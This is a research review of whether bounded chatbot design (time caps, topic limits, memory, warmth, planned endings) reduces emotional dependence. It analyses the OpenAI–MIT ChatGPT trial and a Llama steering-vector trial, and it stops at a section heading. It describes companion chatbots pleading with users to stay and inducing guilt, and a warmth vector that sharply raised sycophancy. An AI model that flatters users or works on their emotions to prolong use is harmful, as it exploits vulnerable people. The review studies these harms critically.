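# Bounded interaction design as a safeguard against emotional dependence on chatbots

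## What a bounded chatbot is and what counts as emotional dependence

Bounded interaction design means building a chatbot so that its conversations have a set goal, length, number or ending. For example, a bounded chatbot might teach one technique for handling worry and then close. The opposite is open-ended companionship, in which chatbot use has no set task or stopping point and the conversation or relationship is itself the purpose. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. People also find company in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some users come to feel that they need the chatbot, and grieve when they lose it. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed limits as a safeguard, on the theory that people are less likely to become dependent on a chatbot with an ending.

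A woman lies awake the night before a performance review. In one version of this example, she opens a program that offers a single exercise for worry. It asks her to put the worry in one sentence, and she types that her manager thinks she is slow. It then asks for the evidence for and against that, and what she could do about it before nine o'clock. She decides to list the projects she finished this quarter. The program shows her original sentence and her plan, and tells her the exercise is over. It closes twelve minutes after she opened it.

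In the other version she opens a companion app, where a character called Theo has stored her complaint about the same manager from March. Theo asks how she is holding up. She types that her manager thinks she is slow, and Theo replies that he has never really seen her and asks what happened today. Each answer brings another question. At half past one she types that she ought to sleep, and Theo replies that the nights are long without her. The conversation has no built-in end, so she has to end it herself. She may well feel better than in the first version, which is part of the difficulty.

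### What a designer can limit

The two conversations differ in at least seven ways, and a designer can set each of them separately.

| What the designer sets | A bounded setting | An open setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | The session ends after 15 minutes | It runs until the user leaves |
| Sessions per day | One | Any number |
| Length of the programme | Six weeks, then access ends | No end date |
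| Topic | One problem, chosen at the start | Anything |
| Memory between sessions | Each session starts afresh | The chatbot retains personal details |
| Warmth of persona | Plain, impersonal wording | A named character with moods and affection for the user |
| How a conversation closes | A summary and a goodbye | Another question, or a plea to stay |

A product can be strict on one row and loose on all the others. Capping Theo at thirty minutes a day would not change its memory, its affection or its plea. A digital therapeutic (software that delivers a structured treatment for a health condition, usually over several weeks) has an end date, but its makers can give it a warm, named guide that patients may consult ten times a day. An assistant with a flat manner and its memory switched off may have no time limit.

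Experiments also limit some settings and leave others open. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT had 981 people talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The programme's length was fixed for everyone, but only some participants received a set topic each day. The researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day and set no maximum. The results therefore bear much more directly on topic limits than on time caps.

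A chatbot's memory, its warmth and how it ends conversations may affect a bond more than a timer does, although they look less like limits. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators cap the memory a chatbot carries from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next, because such memory builds familiarity and speeds attachment. However, they rely on trial data in which memory was not varied.

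Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that design choices that convey warmth by evoking a personality encourage people to treat software as a social being, even when they came for practical help. The strong form of this design is relationship-seeking behaviour, where the chatbot simulates emotion, claims lived experience and appears personally invested in the user. Some products go further and encourage more use instead of capping it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, describes chatbots that unlock new abilities when people visit more often, and others that appear to need a daily check-in from their user.

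Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) have given closings the most thought. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, they put "absence of natural endpoints" first among the traits they consider harmful. An artificial character can persist indefinitely, so the user never reaches a point where leaving is the normal thing to do. They cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or letting it sit idle, and reports of companions saying the prospect hurt them. One user realised that the character's existence depended on visits, and then could not face talking to it for about a day. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses, and the accounts they quote come from people who chose to post about the problem.

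### Dependence, problematic use and overreliance

Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed at losing access to it. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of a person's life, such as sleep, work or friendships. Overreliance means that a person relies on a chatbot for answers or comfort more than is good for them.

Emotional dependence, problematic use and overreliance can each occur without the others. A widower who talks with a companion chatbot for twenty minutes each evening, sees his friends at the weekend and would be heartbroken if the app shut down is emotionally dependent, but his use isn't problematic. A programmer who stays up until four coding with an assistant and misses work the next day may have a problem with use but no feelings for the assistant. A student who no longer decides anything without asking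 ChatGPT overrelies on it, but might not mind switching to Gemini.

Exposure, meaning how often and for how long someone has talked with the chatbot, is different from dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* observes that the same number of hours can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a chatbot that is central to how a person manages distress. A safeguard that cuts hours therefore reduces exposure, but researchers need to measure dependence separately to know whether it has fallen too.

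Overreliance is the hardest of these terms to define. When people use software to make decisions, there is a fairly clear test, which is whether they accepted an output that was wrong. Comfort can't be wrong in that sense, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and set no threshold by amount. From earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours that might signal emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Annotators then coded 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play.

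At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5% (12 conversations). The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because two behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, account for about 62% of everything the annotators flagged, and both are close to normal use on a companion app. Compulsive return, which is nearer to what most people mean by dependence, appeared once. Five conversations contain 60.7% of the flagged messages. Transcripts may also miss harm, since a user who loses sleep over a chatbot may not mention it in the conversation.

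### How researchers measure dependence

Most research on limits relies on questionnaires. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the broader report on the OpenAI–MIT work, describes two relevant ones. The researchers measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9, a short affective dependence scale that Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published in 2022. Participants rated statements about distress at separation and the sense of needing the other party from 1 to 5, with the chatbot as the other party. The researchers measured problematic use with the PCUS, a problematic ChatGPT use scale that Yu and colleagues published in 2024. It also uses a five-point scale, and its statements cover excessive and compulsive use and its consequences. Higher scores indicate greater dependence on the ADS-9 and more problematic use on the PCUS.

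Scores in that trial were very low at the first measurement, taken after one week with the chatbot. On scales with a minimum of 1, the average was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. A safeguard that eliminated emotional dependence could therefore have lowered its average by less than half a point. The standard deviation for emotional dependence was large (0.73), so most people must have scored at or near 1 while a minority scored much higher. A trial in a general population can miss an effect on that minority because everyone else's scores have so little room to fall. The first measurement also came too late to capture any change during the first week of use.

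Questionnaires about affective dependence began with human relationships, and rewording them for software takes some judgement. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted the craving items from a scale for close relationships by replacing the romantic partner with AI and revising any wording that still sounded too romantic. Five experts then rated the new items for relevance and clarity, and agreed almost completely. Their agreement shows that the items read sensibly, but not that missing a chatbot is the same state as missing a partner.

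A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, was designed for chatbots and is named after large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals. People rate 12 statements on a six-point scale, which gives one score for instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model for tasks and decisions, and another for relationship dependency, or reliance on it as something like a companion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two-part structure in Spanish speakers, which suggests that the split isn't specific to one language. Agreeing with one of the statements, that the person uses the model solely as a tool, lowers the relationship score. Responses to that statement correlated only weakly with the rest of the relationship score in Spanish, as they had in other languages. A likely reason is that many people call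 a chatbot a tool but still turn to it when they are upset.

The LLM-D12 leaves out relapse and total loss of control, which clinical addiction questionnaires require. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) therefore treats a high score as heavy reliance, not a diagnosis. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological*, which uses a different dependence scale, also warns against reading a score as addiction or harm, and treats daily hours as a separate variable.

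Many other studies use their own scales, which borrow the concepts of craving, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and withdrawal from addiction research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* objects that such scales may conflate emotional and practical dependence. Someone who panics because ChatGPT is down an hour before a deadline and someone who misses Theo would both agree with a statement about withdrawal. A ban on personal topics ought to help only the second person, and a single total score would obscure that difference.

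### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists disagree about what to call people's bonds with chatbots. In classic attachment theory, which began with infants and their caregivers, a bond counts as attachment only if it has four features, so liking something and using it daily is not enough. The person must want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it as a safe haven when distressed, use it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feel distress when separated from it.

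Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues applied that standard to the existing research in a critical review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan (2026) summarises in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these machines but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They attributed much of the confusion to imprecise terms and to grouping unlike machines together. People grow fond of both animal-like care robots and chatbots built on large language models, but the two have little else in common.

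The records of the review's original database search were lost, so the team had to reconstruct the set of studies afterwards, and they describe it as non-exhaustive. Most of the twelve studies never tested whether chatbots provide a secure base, so the review found no proof that they do but can't show that they don't.

Other researchers do think attachment is the right frame. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way and non-reciprocal, and proposes that it forms in three stages. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment science as the clearest available account of how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one has a theory of how attachment to a chatbot could form, while the other objects that nobody has yet measured all four functions in the same users. Chatbot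 trials tend to measure only the last function, as separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations with the chatbot end. Users can feel that sadness without meeting any of the other three conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations, proposes treating it as a behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) rejects the idea and questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct. No official diagnosis exists. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, found that researchers used the terms addiction, attachment and delegation for overlapping things, and that there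 was a gap between what studies claimed to be about and what their questions measured. Some studies applied the American psychiatric manual's criteria for other behavioural addictions directly to chatbots.

Impram and Szabo do not consider relying on a chatbot for reassurance a disorder in itself. They consider it problematic when a person loses control of their use, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite conflict and real harm. That threshold seems sensible for a clinic but may be too high for a safeguard, because people can be harmed well before they reach it.

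The clearest cases come from companion chatbots that changed or disappeared. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion*, a systematic review, describes Replika users who reported grief and helplessness after mass account wipes, some of whom said they had lost a lifeline. It also covers a study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches broke people's trust in the character and led to a kind of mourning. Nguyen and colleagues cite the closure of Soulmate, another companion app, after which some users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. These people could suffer without having a diagnosis, and it is not clear that anything was wrong with them, since people can be expected to grieve when they lose something they cared about.

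*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, tries to separate the two possibilities. It suggests that the worrying sign is inflexibility, meaning lasting distress or interference with daily life because a person can't adapt when one particular artificial relationship changes. The editorial offers this as a framework to test, not as an established syndrome. It also describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes emotional closeness from social substitution (AI conversation in place of human contact). This helps in judging limits, because a person might feel just as close to a chatbot and still see more of their friends.

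Researchers can test whether bounded design works before this dispute is settled. If people who use a bounded chatbot feel less need for it and cope better when they lose access to it, the limits have helped, whatever we call the effect. Studies do need to report which of these outcomes they measured.

### Why limits might work

The simplest argument for limits is that less time with a chatbot should lead to less dependence. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time per day with ChatGPT had higher dependence scores at the end of four weeks, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how far to go beyond their daily five minutes, so growing dependence may have led them to talk longer. If exposure is the cause, people randomly assigned a time cap should end up with lower scores than people without one. Equal scores would count against the idea, provided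 that the capped group actually talked less.

In social psychology, social penetration theory holds that people grow closer as they reveal more about themselves, and that this closeness leads them to reveal more. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to chatbots, to which people often disclose things they would not tell another person. Limits on topic or memory should slow this cycle. If so, people who discuss impersonal topics with a chatbot will form weaker bonds than people who spend the same amount of time discussing personal ones.

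Shi and colleagues report a consistent result from the OpenAI–MIT trial. Among participants with personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% over the 28 days, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Both preferences barely changed among participants with impersonal topics. However, a stated preference is very different from dependence, and dependence scores in the same trial did not follow this pattern.

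A planned ending might itself help. If Knox and colleagues are correct that people stay partly because no moment for leaving ever comes, a planned ending should cause less guilt and separation distress than a timer that cuts off a conversation of the same length. The prediction is wrong if people feel just as bad after a proper goodbye or come back just as soon. The kind of ending may also matter a good deal. Knox and colleagues give the example of the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s that died if neglected, which distressed many children. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues think this kind of departure might spare people some pain, but nobody seems to have tried it with users of a companion app.

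The last argument is that time away from the chatbot gives people practice at coping alone. Someone who can't reach the chatbot at one in the morning may ring a sister, or find that the feeling passes by itself. If so, people with limits should handle later upsets without a chatbot better than people without limits, and the difference should grow over weeks. A single session can't test this. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* reports an experiment in which people exchanged three turns with a chatbot and then did a coping task without AI, and it notes that so short a contact can't establish dependence. It recommends that longer studies track how often people return, how they react when the chatbot is temporarily unavailable, and whether they try to manage without it. Evidence that people with limits went without comfort and learned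 nothing from it would seriously weaken the argument.

### Why limits might fail

One objection to bounded chatbots is that rationing something can make it more attractive, as people who have tried to give up sugar know. If so, people with a usage cap should report a stronger desire to use the chatbot than people without one, and they should use it more after the cap lifts than they did before it. A steady decline in both desire and use would contradict this. Researchers need to ask participants about this desire directly, because wanting to use a chatbot and liking it can change independently.

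A person who reaches the limit in one app can also open another within seconds, and the first company's data will then look like a success. If users switch this way, minutes should fall in the capped product while total minutes across all chatbots stay the same. Only records from users' own devices, or honest diaries, could reveal this. The editorial on irreplaceability suggests that the most attached users should switch less than people who merely want company or an answer, because a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. If that is right, a cap in a single app would most restrict the people it is meant to protect, which could help or harm them.

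Someone limited to ten minutes per conversation may respond by opening six conversations. Surveys suggest that frequent visits are a better sign of dependence than long ones, so a cap on session length should increase the number of daily sessions and either leave dependence unchanged or raise it. If the number of daily sessions stayed stable under a cap, that would refute this prediction.

Even rare contact might be enough to sustain a bond. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of companion apps talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants had begun to see it more like their own companions. But they all already had a companion, and seem to have carried their habits of thinking over to the new chatbot. The study measured how they saw the chatbot and did not test whether they would have missed it. If sparse contact does cause dependence, people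 new to companion chatbots who use one weekly should come to need it about as much as those who use one daily.

Limits on topic are hard to maintain because people drift from the task to their personal lives. Shi and colleagues argue that much emotional support from AI starts by accident, in the middle of a task. Someone asks for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. They compare this to the way friendships form at work. If they are right, the conversation logs of task-only chatbots should show users disclosing more about their personal lives over the weeks. If the logs instead show users staying on task for months, limits on topic work better than Shi and colleagues suppose.

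## Trials that assigned people something to talk about

People who confide in chatbots differ from people who ask them for recipes, so a survey can't easily show whether personal conversation makes anyone dependent. The OpenAI–MIT trial addressed this problem by assigning topics at random. Fang and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and emailed them instructions every day for four weeks. One group received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Another received a non-personal topic, such as how past events shaped modern technology. The open-ended group could talk about whatever they liked.

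The researchers also randomly assigned how people communicated with ChatGPT. Some could only type, some talked to a chatbot with a neutral, professional voice, and others talked to one with an engaging, expressive voice. Combining the three kinds of conversation with the three modes gave nine groups, averaging 109 people each. At the end, the researchers compared the groups' loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

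The participants were adults with an average age of 40. Nearly half already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but 71% had never used a companion app. "Open-ended" therefore means something narrower in this trial than open-ended companionship. Participants could choose any topic, and most did not use that freedom to start a relationship with a character.

### How long people talked, and who stayed

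Most people did not go far beyond the required five minutes a day. The average was 6.02 minutes a day in the open-ended group, 5.12 in the personal group and 4.92 in the non-personal group. Over 28 days, that is about 2 hours 49 minutes of open-ended conversation, compared with 2 hours 18 minutes of non-personal conversation. Someone who talks with a companion character for an hour every night passes both totals on the third night.

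Many people also left or were removed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%, remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing too many daily tasks, 535 for lacking a survey from the start or the end, and 113 for using the chatbot too little or not at all. The results therefore describe people who were willing to talk to ChatGPT regularly for a month. People who grew bored or uneasy and stopped are mostly missing, though their experiences are relevant to a study of dependence.

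### Why the two versions of the analysis disagree

Fang and colleagues published their analysis in March 2025 and changed its conclusions when they revised it in October. In the first version, which adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot per day, personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended conversation, but tended to be associated with less emotional dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text, but these faded at high levels of use.

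The revised paper, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. Choosing to talk more was still associated with worse outcomes, whichever group people were in. The paper lists adjustments for starting scores, age and gender in its revised models, but none for minutes of use.

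The assigned topic affected how long people talked, so adjusting for minutes can hide the topic's effect on dependence. If open-ended conversation makes people dependent because it keeps them talking, comparing only people who talked for the same length of time removes the effect researchers were looking for.

The adjustment can also make an effect appear where none exists. In a hypothetical trial, half the people in each group are calm and half are distressed. Distressed people talk for two minutes longer than calm people, and free choice of topic adds two minutes for everyone. Dependence comes entirely from distress, and neither the topic nor the time spent talking affects it.

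| Imaginary group | Calm participants | Distressed participants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personal topics | 4 minutes, dependence 1.2 | 6 minutes, dependence 1.8 |
| Open-ended conversation | 6 minutes, dependence 1.2 | 8 minutes, dependence 1.8 |

Both groups average 1.5, so a simple comparison correctly finds that the topic had no effect. Among people who talked for six minutes, however, those in the open-ended group are calm and score 1.2, while those in the non-personal group are distressed and score 1.8. Non-personal topics therefore appear to raise dependence by 0.6 points. Randomisation had made the two groups alike, but adjusting for talking time compares calm people with distressed people.

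In an ordinary linear regression, the size of the distortion follows a simple rule:

adjusted difference = simple difference − (rise in score per extra minute × difference in minutes)

In the imaginary trial, the score rises by 0.3 for each extra minute within each group, and the open-ended group talks for two minutes longer. The adjusted difference between open-ended and non-personal conversation is 0 − (0.3 × 2), or −0.6, so open-ended conversation looks protective. The regression also shows a strong association between minutes and dependence, even though minutes do no harm in this example.

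The same rule shows which of the original findings to doubt. In the real trial, the open-ended group talked for 0.9 minutes a day longer than the personal group, and people who talked longer tended to end up lonelier. Adjusting for minutes would therefore make personal topics look worse for loneliness than they were. The first version reported a difference in that direction, and the revised analysis found no effect of topic on loneliness. The same bias could explain the finding about heavy users of non-personal topics, because people who talk for a long time about an assigned, impersonal subject are probably unusual in other ways. The adjustment is unlikely to have created the personal group's lower dependence, because it should have made that advantage smaller.

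It is still present in the revised figures, but weak. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics had a coefficient of −0.09 for emotional dependence (p = 0.05) and −0.04 for problematic use (p = 0.04). Compared with non-personal topics, they had a coefficient of −0.04 for problematic use (p = 0.03). These differences are all less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and none remained significant after Fang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Comparing three groups in pairs on four outcomes gives 12 possible tests for topic, and there are another 12 for text and voice. At the usual threshold, about one of those 24 tests would look significant by chance.

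The topic could still affect dependence. With a p value of 0.05, the data are compatible with anything from no difference to one about twice the estimate, or nearly a fifth of a point. A difference that large would matter, given how close to the minimum the average person started. Large average differences seem unlikely in people like these after conversations this short, but small ones remain possible.

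The revised analysis also has a milder version of the original problem. Because the starting scores for dependence and problematic use were measured after the first week, the assigned topic could already have influenced them, and adjusting for them would hide any effect from that week.

### Does heavier use cause the harm?

The association between voluntary use and worse outcomes is the firmest result in the revised paper. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* also describes a link between very heavy use and self-reported dependence, both in this trial and among ChatGPT's regular users. Neither finding establishes that time caps would help, because nobody was assigned to be a heavy user. For example, a participant whose partner leaves him in the second week might become lonelier, see fewer of their shared friends, and start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night.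 By the end of the month, his scores would be worse and his use higher, but the breakup would have caused both changes. Adjusting for his starting scores wouldn't account for this, because he was fine when the trial began.

Temperament could have a similar influence. Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it. Someone who likes ChatGPT more would probably talk to it for longer and miss it more, and shortening the conversations might not change how much they like it. Use and distress may also increase each other, so that a bad week leads to long conversations, which then leave less time for the people who might have helped. In that case, a cap would help somewhat. The trial can't separate these explanations.

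The trial's topic assignments also unintentionally changed how long people used the chatbot. People assigned to open-ended conversation used it for 1.1 minutes a day more than those assigned to non-personal topics, and this increase was not caused by their moods. If time alone drove dependence, the open-ended group should have ended up slightly more dependent, but the researchers found no significant difference. However, an extra minute a day is a very small change, and any effect it had can't be separated from the effect of the different topics. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an hour a day is worse than ten minutes.

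### Whom people would confide in

Shi and colleagues used data from the same 981 people to study a different question. On the first and last days of the trial, the researchers had asked participants whom they would choose to talk to in seven situations, including small talk, getting help with a task, and venting or talking about personal issues. Participants could choose a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could pick more than one. Shi and colleagues combined the two human options and focused on personal issues.

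| Assigned conversation | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. The shares for AI and humans add up to more than 100% because many people chose both. Some of the change therefore came from people adding AI to their list of confidants, while others dropped humans from theirs. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people would take a problem to a human than to a chatbot.

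Shi and colleagues then compared the groups at day 28, adjusting for each person's initial preference for AI and whether they used text or voice. Relative to the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38) and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group (1.55 to 3.25). The difference in shares was smaller than the odds ratio might suggest, since 43.2% of the personal group chose AI at the end, a little over twice the 19.0% in the non-personal group. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. They were also lower in the open-ended group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

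The non-personal group makes this result much more convincing than a before-and-after survey would. Those participants also used ChatGPT for a month, answered the same questions twice and read the news about AI, and their preferences hardly changed. In an earlier policy paper on the same data, Shi and colleagues described the shift towards AI as a feature of ordinary exposure. That seems too broad, since the non-personal group had plenty of ordinary exposure. Conversations apparently have to include some personal content before they change whom people would confide in.

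However, the groups differed from the start. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred trials. One possible explanation is that people who dislike the idea of confiding in software dropped out when faced with a week of personal prompts, leaving a group that was friendlier to AI from the beginning. Adjusting for initial preferences corrects for the gap but not for the loss of those people, whose preferences may not have shifted had they stayed.

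Chance differences between groups usually shrink when researchers measure them again, but this one grew from 11.4 points to 24.2, so a chance imbalance on the first day can't explain the whole result. The shift is probably real among people who keep up such conversations for a month, but its size among everyone who starts them is less certain.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort the conversations by subject. It classed 43.1% of those in the personal group as emotional support and empathy, against 9.6% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group. The open-ended group's preference for AI still rose almost as much as the personal group's. A few emotional conversations a month may be enough to show someone that a chatbot is easy to confide in, and further ones may add little. People who choose their own topics may also get more out of each personal conversation,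 because they start it when something is on their mind.

Shi and colleagues also measured 13 behaviours in the messages, and 12 of them predicted both a later preference for AI and a lower preference for humans. The exception was ChatGPT asking about personal information, which predicted neither. The strongest predictor of choosing AI was how often ChatGPT validated the person's feelings, followed closely by how often people shared their problems. An increase of one standard deviation in validation went with about twice the odds of choosing AI. Validation may not have caused the shift, however. As with heavy use, participants influenced these behaviours themselves, and people who are warming to a chatbot tell it more of their troubles and so receive more validation.

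### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In the same paper, Shi and colleagues report two experiments with much shorter contact, each of which recruited about 850 people. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the chatbots and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive. After exclusions, the combined analysis included 944 people who had shared an experience.

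People rated the AI's support above a stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to AI to begin with. But talking with the AI improved opinions of AI in both groups. Afterward, people who had wanted a human rated the chatbot's emotional support as highly as people who had wanted AI had expected to rate it before the conversation. When asked whom they would talk to about their next significant emotional experience, 70.1% of those who had just talked with an AI chose AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked with a human.

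The participants' original choices suggest that most of the gap of almost 25 points after five minutes came from people who talked with a stranger and changed their minds about humans. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that one short session creates a taste for chatbots. According to the counts in the paper, 67.7% of the people who talked with an AI had originally wanted one, so their preference for AI rose by only about 2 points. Among people who talked with a human, 62.2% had originally wanted AI, and that figure dropped by nearly 17 points. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

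A likely reason, based on the ratings, is that people found their human partners much less judgmental than they had feared, although no more supportive than they had expected. Fear of judgment was also one of the main reasons people were initially drawn to AI. If that fear fades after five minutes with a kind stranger, introducing people to someone who will listen might reduce their reliance on chatbots more than shortening their sessions would. However, the experiments measured only participants' immediate answers to a hypothetical question, not whom they turned to afterward.

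The studies also differed in the alternative to AI, which was a stranger in the five-minute experiments and an unspecified human in the 28-day trial. Participants in the longer trial may have thought of a sister or a therapist. That probably explains why most people preferred AI at the start of the short experiments but a human at the start of the long trial. Preferring to tell ChatGPT rather than a stranger about a divorce does not mean that someone has given up on human company.

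### Subject matter and limits

The personal group in the OpenAI–MIT trial had several features of bounded design. Participants received a set topic every day, talked for about five minutes, and finished after four weeks. The non-personal group had the same arrangement and talked for an average of only 12 seconds less a day. Preferences shifted substantially towards AI in the personal group but did not change in the non-personal group. Because the two groups had nearly identical structures, what people talked about can explain the difference, but the structure can't.

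This casts doubt on the idea that a short session and a prompt are enough to prevent a bond. The worry exercise before a performance review is also short, prompted and personal, and a month of such exercises might teach someone to take her troubles to a chatbot. But the exercise follows a script and then ends, whereas ChatGPT could keep offering sympathy for as long as the person kept typing. We can't tell from the trial how much those differences matter.

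The OpenAI–MIT trial also cannot show whether short, prompted personal conversations are safer than long, free ones. To test that, researchers would need to give everyone the same personal topics and vary the limits, for example by ending the conversation after five minutes for half of the participants and letting the others continue. In this trial, the only people without a set topic were also free to avoid personal subjects, and mostly did. The personal group showed the largest shift towards AI, but its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of the open-ended group, so the trial is not good evidence that daily prompts made matters worse than free conversation would have.

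No group had a time cap. Instead, the researchers sent daily reminders to use the chatbot and excluded people who used it too little. A capped group might have behaved differently, especially the minority who would have reached the cap.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare personal with non-personal conversation but can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT left people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been. If all three groups had become equally dependent, comparing them would have shown no difference. A group that wrote in a diary for five minutes a day would have helped, because it would have had the same daily routine and chance to reflect on personal matters, but without replies.

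The personal group became more willing to confide in AI, but its dependence and problematic use were, if anything, slightly lower than the open-ended group's. Someone might find ChatGPT good to talk to after an argument with her brother, become more willing to confide in it, and still not miss it when the study ends. The growing preference could also be an early stage of dependence that takes longer than a month to develop. The final survey came on day 28, while participants were still having regular conversations, so it could not capture how they felt after the conversations stopped.

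## Trials that varied the chatbot's warmth and the number of conversations

The OpenAI–MIT trial randomly assigned what people talked about, but it provides little evidence about how much a chatbot's warmth matters or whether a month of conversations has a greater effect than one conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in two trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In one, 2,028 UK adults signed up for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey after four weeks without it.

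### How the researchers set the warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. They changed its numbers partway through, at layer 31, by adding one fixed list of numbers called a steering vector.

To find the right list, they used nearly 16,000 training examples, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted the list until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The rest of the model stayed the same. The researchers could then set the strength by multiplication:

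steered numbers = original numbers + (λ × steering vector)

They used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The chatbot was cold and formal at −1, behaved as it ordinarily would at 0, and was most relationship-seeking at +1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of its warmth rose as λ increased, and its replies stayed coherent.

Steering the model was more complicated than giving it written instructions to be warm or cold, but it is harder for users to override. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

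The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ rose from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. People with a warm chatbot probably had a more agreeable one as well, so the trials can't separate the effects of affection from those of agreement.

The researchers also randomly assigned topics and memory. Half the participants chose from a menu of personal subjects such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated UK policies with the chatbot, which argued in favour. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that did not. Everyone in the four-week trial had the same session length, frequency and end date, so the trial tested warmth, topic and memory within a programme that was already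 bounded.

### What four weeks of short conversations did

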